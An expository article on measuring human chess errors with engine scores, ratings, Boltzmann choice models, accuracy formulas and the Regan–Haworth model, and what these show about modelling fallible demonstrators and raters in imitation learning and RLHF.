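# Measuring human error move by move in chess, and what it shows about imperfect demonstrators and raters

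## Chess engines, ratings and what counts as a mistake

Researchers use chess to study how people make mistakes because game records preserve every decision, rating systems measure each player's skill, and computer programs now play so much better than people that researchers can use them to grade individual decisions. Psychologists ran small laboratory studies of chess players long before programs were this strong, but online play has since provided far more games to study. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that over a billion games had been played on Lichess, a free chess site, with more than a million new ones a day.

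Much of the interest in measuring chess errors comes from outside the game. Many computer systems learn from people, either by copying what they do or by asking them which of two results is better. People make mistakes, so whoever builds such a system needs a model of those mistakes. For most tasks there is little to build one from, because nobody can say how good each choice was. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) lists what a good test case needs: a very large number of decisions recorded with their circumstances, a task hard enough that even experts fail at it, and an algorithm that can determine which choices were correct. Chess easily meets the first two requirements but only partly meets the third, because even the best programs can only estimate the value of most positions.

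### How an engine scores a position

A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and gives each position a numerical score. The FAQ for Stockfish, a free engine that has dominated computer tournaments for years, describes the basic procedure. The program lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the replies to those. At the end of each line of moves, an evaluation function turns the position into a number, which is higher when White stands better. The program then works back through the moves, taking the highest number wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, until it reaches a score for the current position. It repeats this process at increasing depths, starting with one ply (one move by one player), then two, then three, and so on until time runs out.

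White has 20 legal moves at the start of the game, and either side usually has more later, so a program that examined every move would get only eight or ten plies deep, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore discards most branches and searches a few important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At high depths, version 15.1 examined only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Because it skips so many moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a complete search would have found sooner. Scores can also change when the engine gets more time, so small differences between the scores of two moves are not very reliable.

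Engines traditionally report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Centipawn loss is the engine's score for its best move minus its score for the move the person played, with both scores taken from that person's side. If the best move leaves White at +0.50 and White plays one that leads to −0.50, the loss is 100 centipawns.

Stockfish still reports scores in centipawns, but since version 15.1, released in December 2022, they have not been tied to the value of a pawn. A score of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, now means that the engine would win half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent. A score of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, and in practice almost always a draw. Because the engine keeps getting stronger, the developers have to refit this scale from time to time. The commit note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) describes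 one such refit, on about two million games, after which an old score of 78 centipawns appears as roughly 100. The refit changed the displayed scores but not how the engine plays. Centipawn losses from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies used different versions.

### What a rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength that comes entirely from game results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a player who is $D$ rating points above the opponent, the system predicts an average score of

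$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

per game. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The rating regulations of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), use a printed table in place of the formula and arrive at 0.92 for the same lead, because the table follows a slightly different curve.

After each event, the federation compares the points a player scored with the points the table predicted, and changes the player's rating by the difference multiplied by a factor $K$. For most adults rated under 2400, $K$ is 20. Such a player gains 10 rating points for beating an equal and about 18 for beating someone rated 400 points higher. Newcomers have a $K$ of 40, so their ratings move faster, and players who have reached 2400 have a $K$ of 10.

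Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and only a handful of players are above 2800 at any time. The ratings of two groups that never play each other can drift apart, so a 1600 in one may not equal a 1600 in the other. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system, and keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the average rating there in 2020 at 1525. A rating summarises results and doesn't measure the quality of any particular move. A player can reach 1500 through consistently mediocre play or through good play with regular serious mistakes.

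### Three yardsticks for a mistake

Websites, not Stockfish, label moves as blunders. They base the labels on Stockfish's scores, and each site sets its own threshold. The labels rely on three different measures, which can give different results for the same move. For example, a position might have four legal moves that lose 0, 10, 100 and 440 centipawns.

By the engine's score, the last move is a disaster, the 100-centipawn move is a clear mistake and the 10-centipawn move is trivial. The great advantage of this measure is that it works in any position. Anderson and colleagues chose not to use it to label errors, however, because an engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result under best play and typical play. It is then hard to say what the error is. Labels based on engine scores mix the player's mistakes with the engine's peculiarities, which also change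 from year to year. The scoring rules that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described in 2020 came from human experts, but Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written rules and uses only neural networks to score positions. Engines are also still improving, with Stockfish 19 up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

Win-probability loss measures how far a move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning. Losing 100 centipawns matters a great deal in a level position but hardly at all to someone who is already a queen ahead. The estimate depends on who is playing, and Stockfish's scale describes games between two copies of Stockfish, which play differently from people. To test how much this matters, Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero and that Lichess players had reached about 16 million times in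 October 2025. For each position, Park calculated how far White's results differed from those expected from the players' ratings. The differences in one group of accounts predicted those in another group with no accounts in common, with a slope of 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 full agreement, so they were not just noise. An engine score of zero therefore does not guarantee an even game between people. The typical difference was small, though, at about two percentage points of score, and the position itself may not be the cause, because players choose their openings.

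Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position has a minimax value, which is the win, draw or loss that results if both sides play perfectly from there. This value is known exactly only for solved positions. By this measure, a move is an error if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for instance by turning a forced win into a draw. If the position in the example is a draw and only the 440-centipawn move loses by force, then the other three moves are equally correct, whatever scores the engine gives them.

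University of Alberta's *2024 Evaluating Engines Endgame* (2024) says of the opening and the middle of the game, "No human or computer knows what perfect play is." Perfect play is known for endgames with few pieces, because programmers can start from finished positions, such as checkmates, and work backwards until they have the value of every position with at most a given number of pieces. The stored result is called a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues used one for six pieces, and Lichess now offers free access to a seven-piece one by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced it as the first of its kind.

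Defining an error as a move that lowers the minimax value is exact, but it has drawbacks. A player in a lost position cannot make an error, because the value is already as low as it can go. The minimax value also doesn't distinguish a comfortable draw from one that requires twenty precise moves, although a person would much rather defend the comfortable one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that a softer definition could account for the opponent's likely mistakes, but kept the strict one for its clarity.

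### Demonstrators and raters

People teach a learning system in two main roles. A demonstrator takes actions that the system imitates or draws conclusions from, such as a chess player whose games go into a training set. A rater judges outputs or actions, for example by picking the better of two moves, and developers use those judgements to train or evaluate the system.

Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, to reproduce recorded actions. It copies errors along with everything else, without inferring what the actions were for. Reward inference estimates what a person wants from what the person does or chooses, and represents it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or course of action. When the evidence consists of demonstrations, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

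Raters do most of their work today in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in training chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method: developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the reward model. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Sometimes no correct answer exists, as in Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Even when there is a correct answer, a rater can miss it, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer without a rater. Chess is similar, which makes it possible to see what a rater's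 errors look like.

### The Boltzmann model

To learn from fallible people, a system needs an assumption about how their choices relate to what those choices are worth. The most common assumption is the Boltzmann model. If action $a$ has value $v(a)$, a person chooses it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, v(b))}$$

where the sum runs over all available actions and $\beta$ stands for how reliable the person is. In shorter form, $P(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this kind covers many sorts of human input. For a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the person could have taken. For a comparison, they are the two on offer. Jeon and colleagues also gave a reason for the exponential shape: it is the least committal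 distribution (the one with the highest entropy) for a person who on average comes within some fixed distance of the best reward. The larger that distance, the lower the $\beta$.

In the four-move position, the value of each move is minus its loss in pawns, so the values are 0, −0.1, −1 and −4.4. With $\beta = 2$ per pawn, the four exponentials are 1, 0.819, 0.135 and 0.00015. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities, which are listed below with those for other values of $\beta$.

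| β per pawn | Loses 0 | Loses 10 | Loses 100 | Loses 440 | Average loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.00008 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 3 |

At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ rises, the person almost stops choosing the worst move first, then the 100-centipawn move, while the two good moves stay close in probability until $\beta$ is very high. The value of $\beta$ also depends on the engine's units. After Stockfish's change of scale in September 2026, the same behaviour that gave a $\beta$ of 2 per pawn would give about 1.6.

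Applied to a rater, the formula reduces to a comparison of two values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write it as

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(v(a) - v(b)))}$$

and note that developers typically fix one $\beta$ for all raters and all comparisons. A rater with $\beta = 2$ would prefer the best move to the 100-centipawn mistake 88 percent of the time, and to the 10-centipawn one only 55 percent of the time. This is the same curve as the Elo formula, with values in place of ratings.

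For any positive $\beta$, the model makes the best move the most probable one, because a higher value always means a higher probability. If most players at some level fall for the same tempting error, no choice of $\beta$ will reproduce it. A single $\beta$ also sets the rates of both small and large mistakes. If a player chooses the 440-centipawn move one time in fifty, the model can match that only with a $\beta$ of about 0.7, and it then predicts the 100-centipawn move one time in five, regardless of how often the player actually chooses it.

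Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, attribute part of the problem to the formula basing an action's probability on its true value, regardless of how hard that value is to discover. If two winning moves are worth the same, the formula gives them the same probability, even if one takes one ply to see and the other takes nine. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related objection that a person who fitted the model perfectly would know the exact value of every action and then choose among them with just the right amount of noise, which seems an odd description of a beginner at chess.

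### The known goal

In chess, unlike in most cases of learning from people, everyone knows what the players are trying to do. The rules define winning, and an engine can estimate how much each move helps. A researcher can therefore take those values as given and use the moves to estimate $\beta$. One exception is a player short of time who cares more about the clock than about the quality of the moves, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games.

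In reward inference, the values are unknown. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and value, so an observer cannot tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones by their choices alone. Suppose an observer without an engine watches the player with $\beta = 2$ and assumes that $\beta$ is 10. The observer will conclude that the 100-centipawn mistake loses only 20 centipawns. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's reliability is particularly harmful to reward inference.

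## Average loss per move, from world champions to accuracy scores

The simplest way to measure a player by centipawn loss is to average it over many moves. Guid and Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, did this for the world chess champions in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006). They wanted to compare players who never met, from Wilhelm Steinitz in the 1880s to Vladimir Kramnik in the 2000s. Ratings are poorly suited to this because they measure success against contemporaries. One historical rating system rates Steinitz in 1876 as highly as recent champions, although the standard of play was much lower then.

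### Grading fourteen champions

Guid and Bratko used Crafty, an open-source engine, to score more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games played in matches for the world title. They changed Crafty so that it searched every position to 12 plies, or 13 in endgames, instead of stopping after a set time. A fixed depth gives complicated positions more computing time. It also produces the same scores on any machine, so they could split the work among 36 computers. The analysis still took more than ten days.

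They used Crafty's scores to measure the loss on each move and averaged the losses over all $N$ moves:

$$\text{mean loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |v(\text{best}) - v(\text{played})|$$

Guid and Bratko started counting at move 12, because engines scored openings badly and recent champions had far more opening theory to rely on. They also left out any move where the scores for the move played and the engine's preferred move were both more than two pawns from zero. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may deliberately choose a worse move that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. They thought it would be unfair to penalise either choice.

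José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest mean loss, at 0.1008 pawns, or about 10 centipawns, per move. Kramnik was just behind with 0.1058, and Steinitz was last with 0.2300. Capablanca also made the fewest blunders, which Guid and Bratko defined as moves that lose more than 100 centipawns. Blunders made up about 1.1 percent of his moves and 5.4 percent of Steinitz's. Since each blunder loses at least 100 centipawns, they account for at least a tenth of Capablanca's mean loss and at least nearly a quarter of Steinitz's.

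To check whether Crafty was a suitable judge, Guid and Bratko compared the two players' mean losses within each game and found that the difference correlated strongly with the result (rank correlation 0.89). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every centipawn one player loses moves the score towards the other. The difference between their total losses is therefore roughly how far the score moved during the game, and the score usually ends up favouring the winner. Any engine that can tell a won position from a lost one should do well on this test, even if it is poor at grading subtle moves.

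### Equal complexity

Capablanca was famous for simple, clear positions, in which there are fewer chances to go wrong. To allow for this, Guid and Bratko devised a measure of each position's complexity. Crafty searches to 2 plies, then 3, and so on up to 12. Whenever its best move changes between depths, it adds the gap between the scores of the new best move and the second-best move to the total. If the best move changes at 5 plies with a gap of 0.30 pawns, and again at 9 plies with a gap of 0.15, the complexity is 0.45. Counting the changes alone would rate some easy positions as complex, because an engine can switch back and forth between equally good moves.

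They then divided the complexity scale into steps of 0.1 and calculated each champion's average error within each step. To get the loss expected from each champion in a typical mix of positions, they weighted those averages by how often all the champions together faced each level of complexity. The table shows the results for nine of the fourteen champions, converted to centipawns.

| Champion | Mean loss | Average complexity | Expected loss at equal complexity |
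|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 10.1 | 27.5 | 11.1 |
| Kramnik | 10.6 | 32.3 | 10.5 |
| Karpov | 12.8 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| Kasparov | 12.9 | 31.9 | 13.0 |
| Spassky | 13.3 | 29.5 | 13.9 |
| Fischer | 13.8 | 38.0 | 13.7 |
| Tal | 14.9 | 40.3 | 14.6 |
| Euwe | 17.8 | 35.5 | 17.5 |
| Steinitz | 23.0 | 41.0 | 22.2 |

Kramnik moved into first place. He had trailed Capablanca by half a centipawn per move and now led by about the same amount. The other changes were also small. Spassky, who played quieter positions than most, dropped from fifth to ninth, but only because several champions had almost identical scores. Mikhail Tal, an attacking player, gained just 0.3 centipawns. When Guid and Bratko used the mix of positions from Tal's games instead, Kasparov overtook Karpov.

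The champions' average error rose steadily with complexity, which Guid and Bratko took as a sign that their complexity measure works. However, they used Crafty to calculate both error and complexity. Crafty's scores are probably less reliable in positions where its best move keeps changing, so some of the error measured there may be Crafty's own. Guid and Bratko suggested a psychological study to test whether their measure matches what people find difficult.

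### A judge weaker than the players

Crafty was rated at most 2620, lower than many of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the study had only shown who played most like Crafty at 12 plies. By that test, the modified Crafty would get a perfect score and finish ahead of far stronger engines. Riis also found brilliant moves that Crafty marked as mistakes. It scored a winning rook move by Bobby Fischer 0.41 pawns below another move. A bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001 was crushing, and perhaps the only way to win, but Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and left it out of its top twenty moves. Riis found that Crafty made no misjudgments this bad in Capablanca's games.

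Riis doubted that a stronger engine would fix the problem. Moves that keep a draw all have the same minimax value and differ only in how likely the opponent is to make a mistake afterwards, which depends on the opponent. Even two nearly perfect engines could therefore rank different champions first.

Guid and Bratko answered similar complaints in a letter that ChessBase, a chess news site, printed with Riis's review. Suppose three players find the best move in 90, 80 and 70 percent of positions, and the engine that grades them finds it in only 70 percent. Each position also has ten inferior moves, and anyone who errs picks one of them at random. The engine credits a player with the best move in two cases: when both find it, and when both make the same mistake. If $p$ is the player's accuracy, $c$ the engine's and $n$ the number of inferior moves, the engine's estimate of the player's accuracy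 is

$$p' = p\,c + \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{n}$$

This comes to 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 percent. All three estimates are far too low, but they are in the right order, and the engine shows no particular favour to the player whose strength matches its own. The formula can also be written as

$$p' = \frac{1-c}{n} + p\left(c - \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

When $c$ is above $1/(n+1)$, the accuracy of a random guess, the bracket is positive and a better player always gets a higher estimate. Even an engine that found the best move only one time in ten would rank the three players correctly, although their estimates would be just 0.1 percentage points apart and separating them would take a very large number of positions. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to chess, so it also applies to a human rater who grades more skilled people.

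The argument depends on an assumption, which Guid and Bratko stated, that the engine's mistakes are independent of the players'. Riis objected that they are not. Suppose the engine finds the best move in 70 of 100 positions, and the 80-percent player makes 20 mistakes, ten of which are the same ones the engine makes. This player matches the engine, and so is scored as correct, in 70 positions, 60 where both are right and 10 where both make the same mistake. The 90-percent player, whose mistakes are still independent of the engine's, scores about 63. The weaker player now ranks higher, and analysing more positions would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

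Guid and Bratko went on to test whether this happened with the champions. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger engine, a deeper search or more positions would probably not change the order of two players whose scores differ significantly. Guid and Bratko summarise that work and a later study from 2011 in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept the same places in the ranking at every Crafty depth from 2 to 12 plies. In 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the lowest loss in 95 percent of the combinations of sample and depth. Three stronger engines (Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3) also ranked these three players in the same order at every depth.

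This stability is striking given how much engines disagree about single positions. Guid and Bratko give an example from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. Ten engine versions, all searching 12 plies, gave the same position scores from −0.35 to +0.20, a range more than five times Capablanca's mean loss. Much of the disagreement should cancel out because each loss is the difference between two scores from the same engine, and averaging over thousands of moves reduces the rest.

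The reply therefore holds for large gaps between players but not for small ones. Steinitz lost more than twice as much per move as Capablanca, and no engine or depth that Guid and Bratko tried put him ahead of Capablanca. But when they repeated the full analysis with Rybka 3, Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than he had with Crafty. Guid and Bratko accepted that an engine's style might have a limited effect on the ranking. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that the rankings also varied with depth, and that engine scores do not necessarily converge as the search deepens.

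The repeats also leave part of Riis's objection unanswered. If every engine gives lower losses to players who avoid complications, they will all agree and share the same bias. Guid and Bratko still listed differences in difficulty as an unsolved problem in their later article. The choice of games also affects the champions' order. Charles Sullivan, whose work they describe, analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers. He compared their best ten-year periods and got a somewhat different order.

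The mean losses are harder to interpret than the rankings. One reader calculated that Kasparov's mean loss of 0.1292 pawns per move would let Crafty gain a pawn on him every eight moves, and called that absurd. Guid and Bratko replied that the number only measures how far a player's choices differ from one engine's. The two versions of Rybka gave considerably different averages than Crafty and Shredder did for the same games.

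### From an average to a matrix

An average also hides how a player's losses are distributed. In the example from the previous section, a position has four legal moves that lose 0, 10, 100 and 440 centipawns. Suppose a steady player always picks the 10-centipawn move, while an erratic player picks the best move 43 times out of 44 and the 440-centipawn move the other time. Both lose an average of 10 centipawns per move, about the same as Capablanca. If only the 440-centipawn move loses by force, the steady player never makes a losing mistake, while the erratic player makes one every 44 moves, or about once in a long game. A system that learned by copying the steady player's demonstrations would never learn the best move, while one that copied the erratic player would learn the best move but also learn to play the losing one occasionally.

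CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot asking which of two such players is better. He proposed keeping the whole pattern of errors and using it to predict results. The Chessprogramming wiki outlines the method, which Alliot published in 2017 as *Who is the Master?* Stockfish analysed about 26,000 games by world champions, with more than two million positions, from move 10 onwards. It spent about two minutes on each move and reached an average depth of 26 plies. Alliot used this analysis to build a Markov matrix for each year a champion was active.

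A Markov model treats a game as a chain of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a simple version for chess, the state is the engine's score, and each row of a player's matrix gives the probabilities of the scores after that player's next move from a given score. For a level position, the steady player's row would give −0.10 a probability of 1. The erratic player's row would give 0.00 a probability of 43/44 and −4.40 a probability of 1/44. Applying two players' matrices alternately gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between them, so the weight of a rare blunder depends on how much it changes those chances.

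For champions who actually played each other, the predictions were at least as good as those from Elo ratings. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) gives the predicted scores for ten champions, each in their best year. Magnus Carlsen was predicted to outscore all the others, with results from 52 percent against Kramnik to 60 percent against Rustam Kasimdzhanov. Capablanca was not among the ten, but his absence doesn't settle who was right about him, because Alliot used a stronger engine, included games outside title matches and started analyzing each game two moves earlier, which gives modern opening preparation a little more influence.

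The method compares players in pairs and does not always produce a consistent order. Karpov comes three places below Alexander Khalifman in Friedel's table but is predicted to do better against Carlsen, with 44 percent to Khalifman's 43. Readers of Friedel's article also objected that the method favours quiet players and gives no credit for provoking mistakes. Both objections can be made against a model based on engine scores, because positions with the same score can differ greatly in difficulty.

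### Why equal losses matter unequally

Both the mean loss and the four-move example treat 100 centipawns as the same amount everywhere, but the effect on the result depends on the position. Lichess publishes a formula, fitted to real games, that converts a Stockfish score of $s$ centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,s}} - 1\right) = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,s}}$$

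A player in a level position has a win percentage of 50. Losing 100 centipawns lowers it to 40.9, a drop of 9.1 points. For a player who is already ahead by 800 centipawns, the same loss lowers it from 95.0 to 92.9, a drop of 2.1 points. The drop from the level position is more than four times as large. Guid and Bratko's two-pawn cut-off was a cruder way to allow for this difference, since it counted each loss either in full or not at all.

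The percentage is an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* (2026) explains that Lichess fitted the curve to rapid games between players rated 2300, and that grandmasters in slow games would win more often with the same advantage. Stockfish's own scale describes even stronger players. If an engine that is 100 centipawns ahead wins half its games and draws the rest, it scores 75 percent, while the Lichess formula gives 59 percent for the same advantage.

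The constant in the formula also depends on the engine's units. If a site kept the old constant after Stockfish changed its scale in September 2026, a move that used to lose 7.1 points from a level position would appear to lose 9.1.

### Accuracy scores

Lichess turns each drop in winning chances into an accuracy between 0 and 100. If $d$ is the drop in percentage points, then

$$\text{Accuracy\%} = 103.1668\,e^{-0.04354\,d} - 3.1669$$

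A move that loses nothing scores 100, and a move that drops about 80 points scores zero. The table applies both formulas to the four moves of the running example, first in a level position and then for a player 800 centipawns ahead.

| Centipawns lost | Win% drop, level | Accuracy, level | Win% drop, 800 ahead | Accuracy, 800 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 95.9 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
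| 100 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 2.1 | 91.1 |
| 440 | 33.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 48.2 |

The 440-centipawn move is 44 times as bad as the 10-centipawn one by centipawn loss, and about 36 times as bad by winning chances lost in a level position. The accuracy formula compresses large errors further. A 10-point drop in winning chances lowers a move's accuracy by 36 points, but increasing the drop from 30 points to 40 lowers it by only 10 more. A plain average of move accuracies would therefore fall more after several small mistakes than after one large mistake that lost the same total winning chances.

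Lichess calculates a game's accuracy as the midpoint between two averages of the move accuracies. The first is a weighted mean. Lichess divides the game into overlapping windows, measures how much the winning chances vary within each one, and gives more weight to moves in the windows with more variation. The second is the harmonic mean, which a few low values pull down sharply. Lichess says it tuned the method to match what players expect an accuracy score to feel like.

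Chess.com, the other large chess site, describes accuracy as closeness to the engine's best play on a scale up to 100, but its help page *How is accuracy in Analysis determined?* gave no formula as of September 2025. The current system, CAPS2, replaced an earlier one that spread ordinary human play over the whole scale. Under the old system, a player who found 40 percent of the best moves could get a single-digit score, which upset people. Very good but imperfect games often scored 99.9, which led to accusations of cheating. Chess.com redesigned the score to feel like a school grade, and most results now fall between 50 and 95.

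Accuracy scores from Lichess and Chess.com are not comparable. In the Lichess forum thread *why is lichess vs chess.com accuracy in analysis different?*, a player reported scoring 98 percent on Lichess and 74 percent on Chess.com for the same game.

### Easy positions, opponents and rare errors

Easy positions can still raise a player's accuracy score when centipawns are converted to winning chances. Chess Engine Lab gives an example from the 2026 Candidates, the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion. Javokhir Sindarov built up a winning advantage against Matthias Blübaum and lost it in one move, after which they played a long, level ending to a draw. Blübaum's Lichess accuracy was 95.5 for the whole game but 92.8 for the first 32 moves, and Sindarov's was 94.3 for the whole game but 90.6 for the first 32 moves.

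Chess Engine Lab also tried its own score, the percentage of slow grandmaster games that were less accurate than the game being scored. Cutting the ending lowers Blübaum's score from 69.7 to 21.7 and Sindarov's from 73.2 to 26.7, even though their play in the difficult part is the same.

One-sided games have the same effect, because most moves hardly change the winning chances once the result is nearly certain. Lichess notes that weaker players are often more reluctant to resign, so their games contain more of these moves. A fair comparison requires a measure of how hard each position is. In solved endgames, researchers can relate difficulty to exact errors.

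A player's score also depends on the opponent. If a game starts level and ends in a draw, and the engine's evaluations are consistent, both players lost the same number of centipawns in total, since every gain for one is a loss for the other. A strong player who draws with a weak one therefore gets the same average loss as the weak player. In decisive games, the winner's accuracy is high when the opponent blunders early and leaves easy moves, and lower when the opponent keeps creating problems.

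*Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com* gives a rule for estimating a player's rating from average accuracy. The estimate is roughly 100 Elo points too high for someone who mostly plays much weaker opponents, and roughly 100 too low for someone who mostly plays much stronger ones. A high proportion of draws also makes the estimate too high.

Rare large errors are the hardest to capture in an average. When Chess.com introduced its original score, it conceded in *Better Than Ratings?* that its formula did not easily capture a single blunder that turns a win into a loss. Measuring loss in winning chances instead of centipawns can make this worse. If the steady and erratic players make every move from a level position, the steady player loses 0.92 points of winning chances per move and the erratic player only 0.76. The erratic player looks better because the winning-chances curve flattens as a position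 gets worse, so a 440-centipawn loss reduces winning chances by less than 44 times as much as a 10-centipawn loss. Average move accuracy also favours the erratic player, by 98.2 to 95.9. The harmonic mean reverses the order, with 92.1 for the erratic player and 95.9 for the steady one.

Chess Engine Lab's score can use a generalised mean, which raises each loss to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and higher values give large losses more weight. Raising $p$ to 1.2 is enough to put the steady player ahead, with a mean drop of 0.92 points against 1.43. The games don't determine the right value of $p$, so the score's designer has to decide how much a rare, very large loss should count. Methods that infer a rating from move choices instead model how often players of each strength choose each available move.

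## Estimating skill from move choices with the Regan and Haworth model

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo, and Guy Haworth of the University of Reading built a model that uses a player's rating to predict how likely the player is to choose each legal move in a position. The model can also work in reverse, using a set of moves to estimate the rating of a player who would typically choose them. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 moves in every position, and these scores are the model's only information about chess. Guid and Bratko had scored only the engine's choice and the move played. The extra scores matter because people find the best move more often when it is clearly better than everything else than when four other moves are almost as good.

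### From engine scores to probabilities

The first step is to scale each move's loss by how far ahead or behind the player is. If the position is worth $v_0$ pawns to the player after the best move and $v_i$ after move $i$, the scaled loss is

$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}$$

In a level position, losing 100 centipawns gives a scaled loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The same loss counts as 0.41 for a player who is two pawns ahead and 0.29 for one who is two pawns behind.

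Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, show the pattern behind this scaling in more than three million moves from strong tournaments. Players about half a pawn ahead lost almost twice as much per move as players in nearly level positions, and players half a pawn behind lost more than twice as much. They doubted that masters play half as well with a small advantage, and concluded that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the overall advantage. Lower stakes can't explain the larger losses, because by the Lichess formula a centipawn matters only about 1 percent less at +0.55 than at zero. But unbalanced positions may be harder to play, in which case the scaling hides some real errors.

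Next, the model gives each move a share, which is 1 for the best move and smaller for the others:

$$y_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s}\right)^c\right)$$

There are two ways to turn the shares into probabilities. The simple ratio form divides each share by their sum:

$$p_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}$$

With $c = 1$ and unscaled losses, this is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1/s$. Regan and Haworth instead use a power form, in which each probability is a power of the best move's probability $p_0$:

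$$p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

If $p_0$ is 0.6, a move with a share of 0.5 has a probability of $0.6^2$, or 0.36, and a move with a share of 0.25 has a probability of $0.6^4$, or about 0.13. The value of $p_0$ is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Regan's University at Buffalo lecture notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5*, describe the power form as much better for chess, though not perfect. His August 2025 talk, *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, calls the ratio form "Ubiquitous in AI—but does not work for chess." The 2011 paper also reports better results with the power form but gives no figures comparing the two.

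The parameter $s$, for sensitivity, sets how large a loss must be before the player reliably notices it. A move whose scaled loss equals $s$ has a share of $1/e$, or 0.37, whatever the value of $c$. From a level position, this happens at a loss of about 8 centipawns for players rated 2700 and about 18 for players rated 1600. The parameter $c$, for consistency, sets how quickly the share falls as losses grow beyond that point.

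### The four moves at 2700 and 1600

The table applies the model to the four moves of the running example, in a level position. The fitted values are $s = 0.080$ and $c = 0.513$ for a rating of 2700, and $s = 0.168$ and $c = 0.436$ for 1600. The ratio rows use the same values to show how the formulas differ, although Regan and Haworth fitted them for the power form. Rybka stopped scoring moves more than four pawns worse than the best one, so the move in the last column is slightly outside their data.

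| Model | Loses 0 | Loses 10 | Loses 100 | Loses 440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power form, 2700 | 68.1% | 31.8% | 0.04% | almost 0 |
| Power form, 1600 | 61.3% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| Ratio form, 2700 | 71.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Ratio form, 1600 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5.8 | 64.0% | 35.8% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 53.7% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 0.0009% |

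In the power form, the two players differ little in how often they choose the 10-centipawn move, but the 1600 player is about 120 times as likely as the other player to choose the 100-centipawn mistake.

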